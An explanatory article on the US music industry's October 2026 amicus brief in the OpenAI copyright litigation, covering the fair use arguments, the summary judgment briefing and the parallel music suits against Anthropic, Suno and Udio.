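# The US music industry's brief in the OpenAI copyright case

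## What is the OpenAI copyright case, and how did the music industry enter it?

*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of lawsuits in which book authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft of copying their work without permission to build AI models. Judge Sidney Stein is handling the suits together in the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York. The companies' main defence is fair use (17 U.S.C. § 107), which permits some copying without permission and which courts assess by weighing four factors. At the end of October 2026, organisations of US record labels, music publishers and songwriters filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. These organisations are not parties to the case, which concerns books and journalism rather than songs. They have an interest in the fair use defence because the song generators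 Suno and Udio, and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, also raise it in lawsuits that the music industry has brought against them.

### The parties and the works

The litigation started as separate suits. The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for writers, and more than a dozen authors sued OpenAI on 19 September 2023 (Authors Guild, 2026). The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 (*Training on Trial*, 2026), and other authors and publishers also sued. On 3 April 2025 a federal judicial panel sent these cases, a dozen by Hendrix's count (*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026), to Judge Stein as a multidistrict litigation, in which one judge oversees the exchange of evidence and pretrial rulings for related suits. The suits share a timetable but remain separate, so Judge Stein could decide the authors' case one way and the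 newspapers' case another.

The authors (the class plaintiffs) are the Guild and thirteen writers, including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin. They propose to represent a wider class of authors whose books OpenAI or Microsoft downloaded or otherwise reproduced. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), there are five groups of news plaintiffs: the Times; the publishers of the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and six other newspapers; Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag and IGN; the Center for Investigative Reporting, which runs Mother Jones; and The Intercept.

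The two sides disagree on how many works are at stake. The authors want a ruling on 194 books, while OpenAI (2026) counts 212 in its brief in the authors' case. The news plaintiffs have listed more than 10.8 million articles dated from 1928 to 2024, over 6 million of them from the Times. OpenAI answers that the publishers' own experts trace only 6.3 million of these articles into training data, which would leave about 4.5 million with no evidence of copying.

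OpenAI and the authors suing it agree on part of how it obtained the text of their books. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI employees downloaded books in bulk in 2018 and 2019 from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a pirate library that the US Trade Representative lists as a notorious market. OpenAI accepts that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on book collections from LibGen, but says it used no LibGen material for the later models in the case. For those it used other public sources, including Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of billions of webpages, and it acknowledges that at least some of the authors' books, or parts of them, are on websites of this kind. OpenAI deleted its LibGen files in the summer of 2022, which the authors attribute to legal concerns.

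The news publishers name Common Crawl as well, along with WebText and WebText2, two collections that OpenAI assembled itself. Their list also includes a research dataset of nearly every Times article from January 1987 to June 2007, more than 1.8 million in all. OpenAI obtained it under a licence that PPC Land describes as limited to non-commercial language education, research and technology development.

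The products in dispute are ChatGPT, the programming interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's assistant Copilot. They run on seven models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024: GPT-3, the standard and Turbo versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4o along with its smaller "mini" version. Judge Stein fixed that list in October 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI will face copyright claim related to book downloads, US judge says* (2025), so OpenAI's newer models are outside the case. In the same ruling, he refused to strike the authors' allegation that downloading the books was an infringement in itself, whatever OpenAI did with them next. The authors can therefore lose on training and still win on the downloads, unless OpenAI persuades the judge that downloading and training were a single use.

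### How OpenAI trains a model, and where the copies arise

A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text, and developers build one by having it practise on existing writing. According to its brief, OpenAI first collects between hundreds of billions and tens of trillions of words of text, much of it from the internet. It then removes duplicates, converts the text into numbers that stand for words or parts of words (tokens), and cuts the result into excerpts.

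The next step is pretraining. The model starts with numerical settings, called parameters or weights, sometimes trillions of them, all at random values. The software feeds it an excerpt such as "drink red wine with", and the model calculates a probability for each word that might come next, perhaps 35% for "chicken" and 20% for "beef". The software compares these probabilities with the actual next word in the source and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. It repeats this millions of times with different excerpts. By the end, the parameters hold enough information about grammar, facts and style for the model to write new text one word at a time. OpenAI then trains the model further (post-training) to answer questions and decline certain requests.

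Developers copy a book when they download it, and make more copies when they assemble and clean the dataset and when they train the model. The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs call it undisputed that training involves numerous copies. A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, and a copy can infringe that right even if no reader ever sees it. The plaintiffs therefore have a claim even if ChatGPT never quotes their work, and OpenAI cannot simply deny the copying and needs a legal defence for it.

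The parties disagree much more about what stays in the model afterwards. OpenAI says that pretraining leaves general patterns of language in the parameters, not particular excerpts. As support, it cites its practice of testing the model on text kept out of training, where reciting training text doesn't help. The authors answer that the process encodes their word choice, syntax and sentence structure, and they quote an OpenAI presentation that said the training objective made the models "want to regurgitate" their training text. Both descriptions can be accurate. Training rewards a model for reproducing the next word of a real sentence, and with enough varied text, the most efficient way to do that is usually to learn patterns, except when the same passage appears many times.

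OpenAI accepts that exception. A model can memorize a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data, for instance in reviews and quotations, and may then reproduce it word for word, which researchers call regurgitation. OpenAI removes duplicates partly to prevent this. It also trains its models to refuse such requests and filters their output. Its expert searched 95 million outputs from 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 that reproduced text from the authors' books, all but two of them 32 words or shorter. The authors' expert tried to make the model reproduce the books with more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which gave it a passage and told it to continue. The longest run he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book. These figures come from OpenAI's side, though they are specific enough for the authors to contest if they are wrong.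 They support OpenAI's point that readers do not get the books from ChatGPT, but they don't measure how many copies OpenAI made for itself before anyone used ChatGPT.

The news case also involves copying that happens after training. When someone asks ChatGPT about a recent event, its Browse function turns the question into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing returns links and short snippets, ChatGPT requests the content of the pages that look relevant, and the model writes an answer from what it finds. This process, called retrieval, can involve articles published long after the model finished training, so a ruling on training would not necessarily settle the dispute over retrieval.

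The news plaintiffs want a ruling on five stages of copying: acquisition, training, retrieval (which they call "grounding"), outputs, and a fifth that is redacted in the public version of their brief. For now, they are seeking rulings on retrieval and outputs against Microsoft alone, because they have asked the judge to penalise OpenAI first over its handling of evidence. The New York Times (2026), reporting on its own lawsuit in July, quoted the publishers' lawyers, who accuse OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about whether it could search its training data and chat logs for their articles.

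### The four factors, and who has to prove what

Congress wrote the fair use factors into the Copyright Act, and both sides quote them in identical words. In plain terms a court looks at:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** A use is transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character from the original, and the more transformative it is, the likelier it is to be fair. The court also considers whether the use is commercial, which counts against the copier without settling the matter.
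2. **The nature of the copied work.** Creative writing sits closer to the core of what copyright protects than bare facts do. OpenAI uses this against the newspapers, whose list of works includes sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics.
3. **The amount copied.** Taking a whole work usually weighs against fair use, but the court asks whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose, and a search engine for books, for example, has to copy all of each book to work.
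4. **The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.** The court considers the harm this defendant did and also the harm that would follow if everybody did the same.

Courts have no formula for weighing these factors. The Supreme Court has held that the list is not exhaustive and that some factors matter more in some settings than in others. The authors rely on a 2024 decision in which the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose precedents bind Judge Stein, called the fourth factor "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". OpenAI emphasizes the first factor, citing two 2025 rulings by California judges that found training on books highly transformative.

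Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to raise and prove it. OpenAI accepts that it carries the ultimate burden, but argues that a copyright owner must first identify a market that the law recognises and that the copying has harmed. The news publishers reject any shift of the burden onto them and say the defendants must prove the absence of market harm, according to the summary in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Who bears the burden could decide the fourth fair use factor. Nobody has observed the market for novels or news with and without ChatGPT, all else being equal, and if the evidence on harm is inconclusive, the side with the burden loses the point.

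### Summary judgment

All the parties have asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial. He may grant it to a party if the law entitles that party to win and there is no genuine dispute over a material fact, meaning one that could change the outcome. A dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could side with the party opposing the motion. The judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to that opposing party, and he may not decide which witnesses are more believable.

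That rule shapes how lawyers write these motions. For the purposes of its motion only, OpenAI does not contest that it used one or more of the authors' books in pretraining. It would rather concede that fact and argue that the use was fair than let a dispute over datasets send the case to a jury. The news plaintiffs narrow their request for the same reason. The Times and the Daily News group seek a ruling only on articles that very closely match the defendants' copy. To qualify, 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy, and the two texts must share a run of sixteen words. The plaintiffs would leave the other articles to a jury.

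The authors' motion is also limited in scope. They ask the judge to hold the companies liable for three acts: downloading the books, copying them for training, and passing them between OpenAI and Microsoft. They also ask the judge to reject fair use for each act and to hold Microsoft liable for OpenAI's infringements. OpenAI asks the judge to rule that any use of the books in pretraining was fair as a matter of law.

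Because each motion must succeed on its own, the judge can grant one, grant parts of several or deny them all. A denial would mean that some factual question, such as the effect on sales, needs a trial, and it would not settle which side is right about fair use. Fair use suits summary judgment better than most questions that mix fact and law, because the Supreme Court treats the final weighing of the factors as a legal question for a judge. OpenAI can cite a string of Second Circuit fair use cases decided on summary judgment. The party that did the copying won several of them, including the challenge to Google's book-scanning project.

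### From the motions to the end of briefing

In March 2026, before summary judgment briefing began, Judge Stein agreed to move the deadline for the last round of briefs from 16 October to 6 November. *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases, said the delay meant the case was no longer likely to produce a fair use ruling in 2026.

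The parties filed their motions on 4 September 2026. In the same week, the US Justice Department gave the court a statement in favour of fair use. On 23 October, each side filed its opposition to the other's motions. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's opposition to the newspapers is 37 pages long. The newspapers' own opposition is 76 pages long. According to Albanese's *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), outsiders had until 30 October to submit briefs, and the parties' final replies were due on 6 November.

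OpenAI asked for oral argument in the authors' case, and again in its motion against the news publishers, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported on 24 November that briefing was complete and that the court would schedule a hearing and then decide. No hearing date or ruling on the motions had appeared by early December 2026.

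### An amicus brief is not an intervention

The music industry's part in the case is a single *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court") brief, a filing made with the court's permission by someone who is not a party. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) filed it with other groups, including A2IM, which represents independent labels, and SONA, which represents songwriters.

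The music organisations have not formally intervened in the case, nor sought to. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle*, wrote in the trade publication CMU that they had "intervened" by filing the brief, which is fair in everyday English. In an American court, however, intervention is a specific procedure under Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It allows an outsider to become a party because the case affects its own rights or shares a question with a claim of its own. An intervenor can file motions and submit evidence, can generally appeal if it loses, and is bound by the judgment.

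As amici, the music groups can tell the judge how they read the statute and the precedents, and warn him about consequences in an industry that the parties have no reason to describe. The warning is the more obvious use of their brief, because neither novelists nor newspapers will explain how a fair use ruling would affect a record label. An amicus cannot bring a claim against OpenAI, demand its documents, question its witnesses, settle the case, appeal the result or fill a gap in the plaintiffs' evidence. On summary judgment the judge works from the parties' record, so a statement in the brief about lost income from songs may help him see why a legal rule matters, but it is not evidence of harm to a novel or a news article.

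The judge also does not have to respond to the brief. Federal appeals courts have a rule on amicus filings, but trial courts have no national equivalent and decide for themselves whether to accept them. In August 2026, three publishing trade bodies asked to file a brief in a California case over another company's language model. AAP, N/MA, and STM's *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) cites precedent that a district court has "broad discretion" in the matter. The trade bodies also declared that no party or party's lawyer had written or paid for their brief, a standard assurance that a friend of the court is not acting for one of the litigants.

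The music groups submitted their brief at the end of October, and the judge had not yet accepted it when CMU ran its report on 3 November. Hendrix reports that the judge gave permission on 6 November, in a single approval covering 56 amicus briefs.

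## What does the music industry's brief argue?

The music groups' leading argument is that OpenAI copies books and articles to produce substitutes for them. As they read the law, the copying is not transformative because it serves the same purpose as the originals. They filed the brief on 30 October 2026 and began it by comparing the case with the music industry's own lawsuits. According to Cooke, they tell Judge Stein that the AI services sued in those cases make the same fair use claim as OpenAI, and that "they are wrong".

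### Who signed it

A recorded song usually carries two copyrights. A music publisher usually holds the one for the musical work, which is the composition and lyrics. A record label usually holds the one for the sound recording, which is a particular performance of the song. The signatories include organisations that represent publishers, labels, songwriters and performers.

Cooke names five signatories: the RIAA, the NMPA, A2IM, SONA and the Artist Rights Alliance. Fischer (2026), in *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft*, adds ASCAP and BMI, which license public performances of songs, for example on radio and in bars, and pass the fees to songwriters and publishers. Both journalists introduce their lists with "including", so there were at least seven signatories. Three other groups signed the brief that the industry filed against Anthropic in March 2026, but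 neither journalist lists them as signatories of the October brief.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | March 2026 brief | October 2026 brief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) | Record labels, from the majors to artist-owned companies | Signed | Signed |
| National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) | Music publishers and songwriters | Signed | Signed |
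| American Association of Independent Music (A2IM) | Independent labels | Signed | Signed |
| Songwriters of North America (SONA) | Professional songwriters | Signed | Signed |
| Artist Rights Alliance (ARA) | Working musicians | Signed | Signed |
| ASCAP | Songwriters, composers and publishers | Did not sign | Signed |
| BMI | Songwriters, composers and publishers | Did not sign | Signed |
| SoundExchange | Recording artists and owners of sound recordings | Signed | Not on either list |
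| Black Music Action Coalition | Black artists, songwriters and industry professionals | Signed | Not on either list |
| Music Artists Coalition | Artists and songwriters | Signed | Not on either list |

According to RIAA's March filing, *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2026), RIAA members release most of the legitimate recorded music that Americans consume, and NMPA members own or control the vast majority of compositions licensed for commercial use in the US. The groups also have a stake in the outcome. In March they disclosed that some of the publishers suing Anthropic belong to the NMPA or the RIAA, or are affiliates of members.

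### Purpose, judged one work at a time

Cooke counts three main arguments in the October brief, of which the first concerns transformative use. AI companies often say that training is transformative because what a model produces differs from anything in its training data. The music groups reply that this is the wrong test. They rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation, and their reasoning runs in four steps:

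1. A use is not transformative merely because the result looks different. The court must ask whether the new work "serves a purpose akin to that of the original work".
2. The court must describe that purpose specifically, by asking why OpenAI needed to copy a given book or article.
3. Developers do not feed a model bluegrass or romance poetry so that it can learn "about language or music at large". They do it so that the model can "generate substitutes" that sound or read like bluegrass or romance poetry.
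4. The copying therefore has the same purpose as the original work, and is not transformative.

The second step matters a great deal because its answer depends on how broadly the judge describes OpenAI's purpose. That purpose is far from the novelist's if OpenAI copied a novel to extract general patterns of English, but close to it if OpenAI copied the novel so that a machine could write fiction for people to read. OpenAI calls its use "new, different, and highly transformative". Both descriptions of the purpose fit the same technical process, so a judge who accepts the narrower one, writing fiction, has accepted most of the music groups' argument.

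The third step is a claim of fact, and it is more convincing for a song generator than for ChatGPT. Suno makes songs, and it is hard to think of another reason to train its model on songs. OpenAI trains general models that people also use to write code, summarise documents and draft letters, and a novel may improve a model's English for all these tasks. The groups could answer that people also ask ChatGPT for stories and poems, and that OpenAI wanted it to write them well. But they would need evidence of why OpenAI chose its training data, and amici cannot supply that evidence.

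Looking at each work separately could also hurt the plaintiffs. One romance novel is a tiny part of a dataset that may contain trillions of words. If the judge asked why OpenAI needed that particular book, the answer might be that it didn't. OpenAI would then have no good reason for taking the book, which helps the plaintiffs, but it would also be hard to argue that OpenAI copied the book in order to replace it. The music groups' own example is about whole genres, bluegrass and romance poetry, rather than single works.

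### Human authorship and the Justice Department

The US Constitution lets Congress "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts" by giving authors and inventors exclusive rights for a limited time. The Justice Department drew on that language in September, when it told Judge Stein that a ruling against fair use would "severely hamper" the progress of science and the arts. The music groups answer with a different account of what copyright is for, though Cooke notes that they do not criticise the department directly.

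The music industry groups argue that copyright exists "to encourage humans to produce creative works for the public's benefit". People write and record partly because they can charge for the result. If AI companies may copy that work without permission and use it to "generate digital imitations", people will earn less from their work and have less reason to create. The groups conclude that allowing the copying "affirmatively undermines the constitutional incentives for humans to author creative works".

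Both sides therefore appeal to the same clause. The department stresses the clause's goal of progress, while the music groups stress its method, which is to give authors exclusive rights. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats copyright as a mere obstacle to progress, but it does not show that training falls outside fair use. Every fair use limits an author's exclusive rights, and Congress allows it because new work sometimes depends on copying old work. A court still has to decide whether the loss to authors outweighs the benefit, which depends partly on how much less people would write or record if AI companies paid nothing.

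The clause also covers inventors. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, argues that technological progress matters as much under the clause as creative progress. If so, the judge cannot decide the matter by considering only the effect on human authors.

The disagreement also affects whether the court considers training separately from outputs. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government wants judges to assess each use by itself and to keep internal training apart from public outputs. The music groups' argument is at odds with that separation because they define the purpose of a training copy by the model's outputs. Under the government's approach, the judge could find training fair and still hold OpenAI liable for particular outputs, while under the music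 groups' approach, a model's ability to produce substitutes would count against the training itself.

### The March brief against Anthropic

Seven months earlier, eight of the groups had made a different argument to another judge, in a brief filed in California on 30 March 2026. It supported the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO, which accuse Anthropic of copying song lyrics to train Claude. Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA, NMPA, and more file amicus brief backing UMG, Concord and ABKCO* (2026) describes the brief's two core arguments, that AI-made music already replaces human music in the market and that AI companies can already buy training licences. Both concern the fourth factor, and the groups told the court they were focusing on it because they were "uniquely situated" to describe the harm.

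The music groups base their argument about substitution on the wording of the fair use factor on market effect, which does not limit the kinds of effect a court may consider. They say that Claude can write lyrics for thousands of songs in the time a person takes to write one, and that those lyrics can take listeners and income from human songwriters even if they repeat none of the songwriters' lines. They conclude that the court should count this loss as market harm.

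That conclusion depends on market dilution, the theory that AI-made works harm a copied work by crowding its market, even if they don't reproduce it. The groups took the theory largely from Judge Vince Chhabria's 2025 ruling in a suit that book authors brought against Meta. Meta won that case, but Chhabria wrote that better evidence of dilution could defeat a fair use defence. CMU's *Music industry trade bodies join forces with music publishers* (2026) explains that, under this theory, a copyright owner can point to harm across a category of works, such as lyrics, without proving that the copied song itself lost value.

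The groups' best example is how streaming services pay. A service divides a pool of royalties among copyright owners according to their share of plays. Suppose the pool is $1 million and a publisher's songs get 1% of plays, so it earns $10,000. If AI-made tracks then take 10% of all plays, evenly from everyone else, the publisher's share drops to 0.9% and its income to $9,000, even if nobody has copied any of its lyrics.

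To show the scale of the problem, the groups cite the streaming service Deezer, which said in September 2025 that it was receiving more than 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 28% of new deliveries. By November the figure was above 50,000, or 34%. Music Business Worldwide adds that it later passed 60,000, about 39%. These figures count uploads, but royalties depend on plays, so a track that nobody listens to takes nothing from the royalty pool. The groups also cite a 2024 study for CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, which forecast that generative AI could cut creators' revenues by 24% within a few years.

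The evidence also does not directly involve the defendant. The tracks on Deezer are finished recordings made with other companies' tools, while Claude writes words. The groups reply that some song generators use a language model to write their lyrics. That makes harm from AI-written lyrics plausible, but it does not show how much of that harm the court should attribute to Claude.

The groups also answer the objection that copyright does not protect anyone from competition. They argue that copying whole lyrics for training is infringement unless a defence applies, so the dispute is about copying, and the fair use test requires the court to consider how that copying affects the market. In another 2025 case, Judge William Alsup had compared training with teaching schoolchildren to write, which may also lead to many competing works. The groups cite Chhabria's answer that teaching schoolchildren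 does not let a single person produce countless works with so little effort. According to an April report by CMU (2026), Anthropic's supporters replied that copyright law "favours competition from new, non-infringing works".

The groups' second argument in the March brief is that when developers can buy training licences, a company that copies without paying deprives owners of real income and weakens a growing market. They cite Universal's and Warner's agreements with Udio and with Stability AI, a developer of AI media tools. They also cite deals that all three major record companies signed with KLAY, a new music platform, and a licence from the publisher Kobalt to the audio company ElevenLabs. For lyrics, they cite agreements between the three largest music publishers and Musixmatch, a lyrics database.

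AI companies object that this reasoning is circular. If training is fair use, nobody owes a fee for it, so a court cannot treat the missing fee as proof that training is unfair. The groups answer that the reasoning is circular only when the market is imaginary, and that courts may count losses in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". They add that Anthropic, which was raising money at a valuation of $380 billion, could afford to pay.

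### What changed by October

The March brief discussed purpose only near the end. There, the groups objected that some courts disregard lost licence fees because they assume that training is transformative, when the Warhol ruling requires them to examine its purpose first. In October they opened their legal argument with that point and developed it fully, using the genre examples as support. Cooke observes that the industry continually refines and reprioritises its arguments as the wider debate develops.

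The new order suits the case because OpenAI relies mainly on the first factor, and a brief that dealt only with market harm would leave that part of its defence unanswered. Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI* recounts that the Justice Department had also attacked market dilution in the meantime. An argument about purpose gives the plaintiffs a way to win on the first factor even if the judge rejects dilution on the fourth. But both arguments share a weak point, since they need the judge to accept that a model's outputs are substitutes for the works it was trained on.

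The Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, follows a similar order in its brief for the plaintiffs in the same case (Copyright Alliance, 2026). It first denies that training has a transformative purpose, then turns to licensing markets.

The constitutional argument also became more prominent. In March the groups had mostly relied on judges for the point about incentives, for example by quoting the Supreme Court's remark that licence payments encourage artists to create original work. In October they presented it in their own words as the purpose of copyright, after the government had told the judge that progress required the opposite result.

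Despite the change of emphasis, the groups may have repeated their March points about substitution and licensing in October, after the argument about purpose. But the March text cannot establish what their second and third arguments were in October, because they wrote it for a different judge, about lyrics, and before the government took a position.

The groups had also changed approach before. In an earlier brief supporting the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction in the Anthropic case, several of the same groups compared AI companies with Napster, the file-sharing service that record labels defeated in court in the early 2000s. TorrentFreak's *RIAA Backs AI Copyright Lawsuit Against Anthropic, Sees Similarities with Napster* covered that filing. The comparison made AI companies look like pirates, but it was limited because Napster's users received the songs themselves, while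 Claude's users mostly do not receive the lyrics it trained on. The later briefs address that difference more directly by arguing that new material can do harm even if it copies nothing.

### From songs to novels and news articles

The argument about purpose applies to novels with little change. People read romances for pleasure, and a model that writes romances serves the same purpose. The music groups' example includes romance poetry, which is closer to the authors' books than bluegrass is. The argument fits news less well. Newspapers report recent events, and a model cannot learn about events that happened after its training data was collected from that data. ChatGPT reports those events through retrieval, which an argument about training does not cover.

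The music industry's market dilution argument was first made about books. Chhabria was writing about authors, and the March brief quotes a 2025 report in which the US Copyright Office warned that thousands of AI-made romance novels could reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training. Novelists can therefore use the theory directly, but their opponents can use romance novels as an example too. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's reply that *Bridgerton*'s author has no right to keep competing romances off the market if they do not infringe hers, an objection that also applies to songwriters.

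Books and newspapers differ more from music in how they lose money. Most novels earn a royalty on each copy sold, and newspapers earn money from subscriptions and advertising, so neither usually shares a pool of money with every other work on a platform. E-book subscriptions are an exception. Amazon's Kindle Unlimited pays authors from a common fund according to how many of their pages people read, so AI-made books could reduce a novelist's share much as AI-made tracks reduce a songwriter's share of streaming royalties. For ordinary book sales, the authors would have to show that readers bought an AI-made book instead of theirs, and Deezer's figures are not evidence of that.

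Of the March brief's arguments, the one about licensing applies most directly to news. The groups cited OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, Vox Media, Time and The Atlantic, and Amazon's deal with the New York Times. They offered less on books, but Music Business Worldwide reports that book and news publishers filed a parallel brief the same day, with a long chart of text deals that includes the publisher HarperCollins. In California, the music groups also relied on several Second Circuit decisions about lost licence fees, which are only persuasive there but bind Judge Stein in New York.

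The claim that licensing is easy is harder to extend beyond music. Labels and publishers already license millions of songs to streaming services and have systems for finding owners and paying them. The March brief suggests that other industries could copy this model, but an AI company that wanted millions of books and articles would have to deal with many more owners, some of whom nobody can trace. The groups answered that a developer should leave out what it cannot license.

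US copyright law (17 U.S.C. § 114) lets the owner of a sound recording stop others from copying its actual sounds, but not from making a new recording that merely imitates it. A label has no claim under its recording copyright against an AI-made track just because the track sounds like one of the label's artists, so it has to rely on the copies the developer made for training. Novelists and newspapers face no equivalent rule, although they cannot own a style or a fact either. The training question therefore matters even more to record labels than to the plaintiffs whose case will decide it first in New York.

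## Which of the music industry's own lawsuits raise the same question?

All of them do, in part. Music publishers and record labels have brought at least eight copyright suits in US courts that are still open against Anthropic, Suno and Udio, and in each one they accuse a company of training a model on songs without permission. Fair use is the main defence to that accusation. Most of the suits also contain claims about how the company obtained the songs or whether it removed the songwriters' credits, and a company could lose on those even if a court found the training fair. These are the main suits:

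| Suit | Court | Works | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal, Concord and ABKCO v. Anthropic (October 2023) | Northern District of California | Lyrics of 499 songs | Judge Lee heard summary judgment motions in October 2026 |
| The same publishers v. Anthropic and two of its founders (January 2026) | Northern District of California | 20,517 musical works | Judge Lee dismissed claims on 4 November 2026, with leave to amend |
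| BMG v. Anthropic (March 2026) | Northern District of California | 493 musical works | Hearing on partial dismissal due on 24 February 2027 |
| Sony Music and Warner Chappell v. Anthropic (2026) | Federal court in California | Lyrics and sheet music | Complaint filed |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno (June 2024) | District of Massachusetts | 560 sound recordings | Summary judgment motions due by 22 June 2027 |
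| Universal and Sony v. Suno (September 2026) | District of Massachusetts | 60,202 sound recordings | Suno has answered and requested a stay |
| Sony v. Udio (June 2024) | Southern District of New York | Sound recordings | Universal and Warner have settled, Sony has not |

### The lyrics of 499 songs

The suit most like the OpenAI case is the first one that the publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO brought against Anthropic. Claude, like ChatGPT, is a general language model, and lyrics are text. Both sides have asked for summary judgment on fair use, and Judge Eumi Lee received their motions months before Judge Stein received those in the OpenAI case.

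Judge Lee's earlier rulings left the fair use question open. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) recounts that in January 2025 the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to maintain safeguards against Claude reproducing copyrighted lyrics. Two months later, Judge Lee refused the publishers a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained Anthropic before trial. She reasoned that damages could make up for any harm. The publishers had argued that Anthropic was shrinking their licensing market. She replied that they were asking her to define a licensing market for AI training while fair use was still unsettled, Reuters reported (Brittain, 2025).

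The publishers moved for partial summary judgment on 23 March 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they say that Anthropic copied all 499 lyrics to train Claude, which then gave users the lyrics themselves, distorted versions and newly written substitutes. They argue that the training was not fair use because Anthropic wanted Claude to be able to answer requests for lyrics. Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker*, a survey for the law firm McKool Smith, reports that they went further in a later brief, arguing that lyrics are useful as training data only for generating lyrics.

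Anthropic gives a different account in its cross-motion of 20 April, which PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises. Anthropic says it collected the lyrics as part of text from the web and trained on them along with billions of other copyrighted works. Its lawyer Sonal Mehta argued in court that the training was transformative, and Anthropic says it helps Claude understand language for work in science, business and education, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). The publishers' claim that lyrics can only teach a model to write lyrics looks too strong, since lyrics also contain ordinary English, slang and rhyme. Their argument would be stronger if they could show that Anthropic valued the lyrics for songwriting in particular, which is a question of fact that could need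 a trial.

The evidence of market harm is thin so far. The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, told Judge Lee that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months. That is about 650 a day, compared with the 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day that Deezer was receiving, and a request for lyrics may never lead to a released song. Judge Lee asked the publishers to explain how Claude's lyric writing threatened demand for their works. Anthropic also quotes Universal telling investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". Universal had a reason to reassure its investors, but the remark is awkward for a plaintiff that relies on market dilution.

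Anthropic also argues that the person who writes the prompt, not Anthropic, makes any copy that Claude produces, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence. If Judge Lee agrees, the publishers can't fall back on secondary liability, which can make a company answerable for its users' infringement, because they gave up their two secondary claims on 19 April, the day before Anthropic filed its motion (Concord Music Group, 2026). They now have to show that Anthropic itself copies the lyrics when Claude answers a user.

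That late change also delayed the case. Judge Lee paused the three music suits then before her for 90 days and moved the hearing from 15 July to 21 October, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026).

At the all-day October hearing, Judge Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence and said that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also wondered how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case. She was less patient with Anthropic at another hearing on 30 October. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she called its fair use arguments "slippery" and had an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute.

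The law treats these categories differently. If Claude gives a user the words of an existing song, it has produced a copy that needs a legal defence. A lyric that mixes pieces of several songs may take too little from any of them to infringe, or may change them enough to be transformative. An entirely new lyric copies nothing that copyright protects, so it matters only as possible evidence of dilution. Judge Lee will find it hard to say what her ruling covers until she knows which kinds of output the parties are arguing about.

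No fair use ruling in the case had appeared by early December 2026. The judge's remarks are weak evidence of how she will decide, because judges often challenge arguments to test them, and she asked both sides hard questions.

### More than 20,000 songs, and the claims dismissed on 4 November

The same publishers have a larger suit against Anthropic, seeking more than $3 billion. It arose from the book authors' case against the company. The publishers said they learned from Judge Alsup's rulings in that case that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download pieces of a file from one another (torrenting). In August 2025 they asked to add claims about this to their first suit, but the court refused on 8 October (PayAuthors, *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims*, 2026).

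So they filed a second suit in January 2026 against Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and his co-founder Benjamin Mann. They allege that Anthropic torrented books of lyrics and sheet music from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi.

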